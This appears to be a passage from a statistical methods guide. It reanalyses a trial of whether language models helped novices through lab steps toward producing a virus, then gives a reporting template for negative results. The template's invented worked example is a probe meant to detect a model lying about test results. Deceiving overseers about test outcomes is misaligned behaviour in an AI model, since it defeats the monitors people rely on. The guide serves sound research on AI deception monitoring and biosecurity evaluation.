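Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people instead of activations. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless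 virus.

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A one-sided test of whether the models helped gave p = 0.759. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion and describe the trial as underpowered.

Random assignment of individuals makes the 153 people reasonable independent units. However, only nine succeeded, which is too few for a precise estimate. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The interval for the difference between the two rates is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points.

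The researchers set no margin for a negligible effect, but they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed, and hoped to detect that difference. The data exclude a gain of 21.6 percentage points but not the equivalent ratio of 2.15. Someone estimating how many more attempts would succeed needs the ratio, because an increase from 1% to 2% still doubles the number of successes. If language models made no difference, a trial would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling from a base rate of 6.6%.

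Hong and colleagues afterwards used the internet group's success rate to calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

The cell culture task works as a partial positive control because many more people completed it. In total, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The trial may therefore have detected a benefit on a task that enough people completed for a difference to show, though this was one of several tasks and analyses.

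Other secondary results also favor the language-model group. A Bayesian model fitted afterwards to all five tasks estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people appear at every step and those who fail an early step can't reach the later ones.

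A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices with dangerous biology" would go well beyond these data. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The main result supports this claim:

Access to mid-2025 language models multiplied novices' success on the three-task sequence by at most about 2.6. The trial's main result is consistent with a doubling, no effect or a large fall, and its secondary results lean towards a modest benefit.

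### A reporting template

Authors can fit the essential evidence for a negative claim about an internal signal into one paragraph:

> We tested whether [signal], computed from [model, layer, tokens and pooling rule], ranks [positive examples] above [negative examples]. The test set had [number] positives and [number] negatives from [number] independent [scenarios or prompts]. [Source] supplied the labels, with estimated error rates of [rates]. Before the test, we chose a margin of [range] based on [the decision it would affect]. The AUROC was [estimate], with a 90% interval of [range]. The same procedure found a [planted or natural] signal with an AUROC of [size] in [number] of [number] attempts. The data exclude [effects] and leave open [effects, settings and other probes].

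For an invented deception probe, the completed version might read:

> We tested whether a linear probe on layer 20 of our model, averaged over the reply, ranks lies about test results above honest answers. The test set had 600 lies and 600 honest answers from 1,200 separate scenarios. Two people checked every label against the test logs, and we estimate that at most 1% are wrong in each class. Before the test, we decided to treat an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 as negligible, because we would not maintain a monitor that weak. The AUROC was 0.51, with a 90% interval of 0.483 to 0.537. When we planted a signal with an AUROC of 0.60, the same procedure found it in all 20 attempts. The data exclude an AUROC of 0.55 or more for this probe on this kind of lie. They do not rule out that other probes work, that this probe detects other kinds of lie, or that it catches a small share of these lies at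 a strict threshold.

A paper that uses steering or ablation should report the change in behaviour instead of the AUROC, along with how much the intervention changed the model and how far the outcome could have moved.

Ferrara's list of outcomes and permitted claims is a useful addition. A team can write a short version before collecting data:

| Result | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Interval inside a margin chosen beforehand, positive control found | "Negligible for this use" |
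| No margin chosen beforehand, positive control found | "The data exclude effects larger than ..." |
| Interval includes both no effect and effects that matter | "Unresolved" |
| Positive control missed, or outcome had no room to change | "This experiment could not have found the effect" |
| Only a few examples inspected, with no comparison group | "We did not see it in these [number] examples" |
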